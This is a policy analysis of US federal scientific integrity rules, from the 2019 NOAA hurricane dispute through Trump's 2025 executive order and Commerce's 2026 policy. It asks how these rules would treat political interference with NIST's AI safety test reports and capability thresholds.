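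Volz recommended no punishment for either of them. He called for training and clearer procedures, including an agreement that NOAA would control the scientific content of severe weather messages and Commerce could comment on the policy content. NOAA's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, had filed one of the complaints and regretted that Jacobs faced no penalty, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In 2025, Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA, and the Senate confirmed him that October.

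The policy applied only to NOAA personnel, so the panel could not judge Mulvaney, Ross, Walsh or Dewhirst, and it did not interview several people heavily involved. The formal blame therefore fell on two people who had thought the statement was a bad idea and who, as Volz acknowledged, had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham.

The inspector general could examine the department's role. She concluded that the department had led a "flawed process" and required NOAA to issue a statement that did not serve the agency's interests, but she did not assess whether anyone had broken the integrity policy. She also accused the department of obstructing publication of her full report, which the department denied, according to Government Executive's *IG* (2020).

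### Integrity rules from 2021 to 2026

Volz had recommended that Commerce adopt an integrity policy covering its own political leaders. The department did so on January 15, 2025, more than four years later and five days before Biden left office.

In a memorandum on January 27, 2021, Biden told agencies across the government to strengthen their scientific integrity policies and protect science from improper political interference. The National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) then gave agencies a common definition of scientific integrity and a model policy to adapt. The definition covered honesty and objectivity in doing, managing, using and communicating science, and named "protection from inappropriate influence" as a hallmark of integrity.

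NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) applies to "all NIST staff members (Federal and Associates), political appointees" and several other groups. It defines political interference to include interference "motivated by political considerations". Under the policy, officials may set research priorities but may not suppress or alter findings for political purposes, and reviews before publication may not cause "unreasonable delay".

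Trump revoked Biden's memorandum on his first day back in office, in an executive order mainly about energy. On May 23, he signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025), which required agencies to replace the policies they had written under the memorandum. Until they wrote new ones, they had to return to the policies in force on January 19, 2021, the day before Biden took office. They also had to undo any positions or organizational changes they had created under the memorandum.

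The order sets nine standards for government science, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review. It prohibits fabrication, plagiarism and falsification, which includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the record misrepresents the research. The White House science office issued detailed guidance on June 23 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *White House OSTP Issues Agency Guidance for Gold Standard Science*).

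The Department of Commerce had paused its new policy by August 2025. The department's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) promised a replacement by the end of the year, but none took effect until August 19, 2026. NIST's own rules were therefore the main protection in June 2026, when officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

The Department of Commerce's new policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), covers "all persons at the Department who are engaged in Science" or who manage scientific activities or handle scientific information, and it explicitly names political appointees. This closes much of the gap that the hurricane case exposed, because the policy would now probably cover a department lawyer who rewrote a NIST finding, although it would still not cover a White House aide.

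The new policy places weaker limits on officials. It prohibits research misconduct and requires honesty, objectivity and transparency, but it doesn't mention political interference or the suppression of findings.

It is unclear how much of NIST's stricter 2024 policy still applies. Trump's order sent agencies back to their older rules, and in August 2025 NIST was rewriting its directives to include the nine standards. The older policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2019), covers federal employees and associates "engaged in scientific activities" but does not name political appointees. On its public page about the program, NIST still promises research free from political interests "not essential to the practice of science", but by August 2025 it had removed an earlier sentence about protection from inappropriate influence.

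### Who judges a complaint

Under Trump's order, the agency head chooses a "senior appointee" to direct the handling of complaints. The appointee must be someone the President appointed, someone acting in such a post, or a senior executive from outside the career civil service. Unless a law provides otherwise, this process is the "sole and exclusive means" of handling alleged violations. In 2019, by contrast, NOAA's scientific integrity officer decided to bring in outside investigators.

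Under the Commerce policy, bureaus with their own procedures, including NIST, may keep handling complaints themselves but must send confidential reports to the department's scientific integrity officer twice a year. For other parts of the department, that officer has 14 days to decide whether a complaint deserves an investigation. If it does, the officer appoints a committee of three subject experts, a lawyer and an experienced chair. The committee has up to 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report, but the officer makes the final decision.

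The integrity officer reports to the Deputy Secretary, who is a political appointee. If the Secretary doesn't name an officer, the Deputy Secretary or a delegate does the job. The policy reduces this conflict of interest by sending complaints about people directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to the inspector general. That rule would probably have covered Walsh in 2019, but it doesn't clearly cover a Secretary who gives the instruction personally. The President can also dismiss an inspector general.

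After a finding, the policy also requires disciplinary or corrective action, ranging from a written warning to dismissal. As written, this is tougher than what happened to Jacobs and Roberts, but a supervisor could satisfy the requirement with a training course.

### Arguments over the 2025 order

Supporters see the order as a response to real failures. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents it as a way to rebuild public trust. Marlo Lewis, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, called it "a sea-change in national policy" in the institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

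The order includes the criticism that under Biden the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accepted a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. Anyone troubled by Commerce lawyers rewriting a hurricane message has reason to be troubled by that too. One could also argue that an official who answers to the President should oversee complaints, because career scientists may be too ready to protect their colleagues.

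Critics object less to the nine standards than to who enforces them. In *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences called the order's aim "noble, albeit confusing" and said the order oversimplified the evidence on public trust. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a nonprofit that supports government whistleblowers, complained in *Trump's Scientific "Gold Standard" Sets Absurdly Low Bar* (2025) that the June guidance set no limits on political suppression. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *With New Guidance, Trump Administration Deceptively Targets Scientific Integrity* accepted that scientists already follow many of the recommended practices but argued that the guidance left out critical protections.

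The critics have the better argument about enforcement. Reproducibility and peer review help catch bad science, but the forecast in Alabama was sound, and officials criticized it for political reasons. A complaint about similar conduct would now go to a process that a political appointee directs.

Congress could make the protections more durable by writing them into law. Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, has repeatedly introduced a Scientific Integrity Act, which would ban suppressing or altering findings and require agencies to have career integrity officers. The House Science Committee approved a version 25 to 6 in October 2019, the month after the hurricane dispute. Tonko introduced it again in 2025, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

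### An altered report, a withheld report and an edited framework

The current Commerce policy would treat some kinds of interference with NIST's AI work very differently from others. The examples below use the hypothetical test in which 25% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help and 10% do so without it.

| What an official does | Likely status under the Commerce policy |
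|---|---|
| Changes the measured increase from 15 percentage points to 9 | Violation |
| Keeps the 15, but opens the report with "most novices failed even with the model" | Arguable |
| Delays the report to remove classified test tasks | Lawful |
| Withholds the report because it would embarrass an American company | Unclear |
| Deletes a recommendation from the AI RMF | Lawful |
| Changes a statement that safeguards are "brittle" to say they are "reliable", against the evidence | Probably a violation |

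Changing the 15 to a 9 is falsification under every version of the rules, whoever orders it. The misleading opening, which resembles what happened in 2019, is harder to judge. The official could deny having falsified anything, because 75% of the novices did fail and a careful reader could still find the correct figures further down. A scientist could reply that the opening violates the duty of objectivity. NIST's 2024 policy would strengthen the scientist's case, because it forbids officials to ask for changes in presentation that compromise the accurate representation of findings.

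The same policy would probably prohibit withholding the report to spare a company embarrassment. Under the Commerce policy, the scientist would have to argue that withholding it violates the general duty of transparency, or that publishing some results and omitting others misrepresents the research. The second argument would be fairly strong if NIST published a Chinese model's result from the same study and left out the American model's, but much weaker if NIST published nothing.

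Trump's order directs agencies to release, "in a timely manner", scientific information that they reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. A report that a popular model helps novices make pathogens would seem to qualify. But the duty applies only as far as practicable, and it allows for policies that protect national security and confidential business information. For work related to national security, the agency head has "sole and exclusive discretion" over whether the order applies. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore exempt most of CAISI's tests from the publication duty. The Commerce policy has no comparable exemption, so falsifying a secret result would still violate it.

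Editing a framework is usually lawful because a framework mostly gives advice. Trump's order does not apply to the "non-scientific aspects" of decisions, and even NIST's 2024 policy accepts that appointees may set priorities. So the White House could have NIST drop its recommendation on workforce diversity, as the Action Plan requested. NIST could probably also leave out a factual statement, since a framework doesn't have to include every relevant fact. But NIST would misrepresent researchers' findings if it kept a statement about safeguards and reversed its meaning without evidence.

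### Changing a threshold without changing a result

A capability threshold is harder to protect because an official can change the conclusion without changing any measurement. In the hypothetical test, the best estimate of the increase is 15 points, but the true increase could plausibly be as low as 8. If the threshold is 10, the model exceeds it when NIST uses the best estimate, but not when NIST requires 95% confidence that the increase is above 10.

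Both are honest ways to use the same data, so integrity rules can't determine which is right. An administration that openly chooses the one more favorable to the developer is making a policy choice about acceptable risk, just as it would by raising the threshold.

It is a problem when officials choose a rule after seeing the result and present it as a scientific correction. NOAA did something similar in its 2019 statement. The Birmingham forecasters had made a practical judgment that a small and falling chance of strong winds was not worth alarming people about. Five days later, officials in Washington effectively replaced that judgment with a threshold of zero and described the difference as an inconsistency with the data.

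Trump's order could also affect the choice of threshold. It discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. An AI-assisted pandemic might be highly unlikely in any given year, but it is plainly pertinent to guidance on catastrophic misuse, so the exception should apply. An appointee who disliked a strict threshold could still use this language to attack it.

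NIST could make this kind of manipulation more visible by publishing the threshold, the test method and the rule for handling uncertainty before it tests a model. The Department of Commerce is familiar with the idea, since its 2025 plan described funding for researchers who register their study methods in advance. Officials could still change the threshold afterward, but they would have to change a published rule instead of reinterpreting a result. If a test must stay secret, NIST could give the rule to the inspector general or its congressional oversight committees before testing begins.
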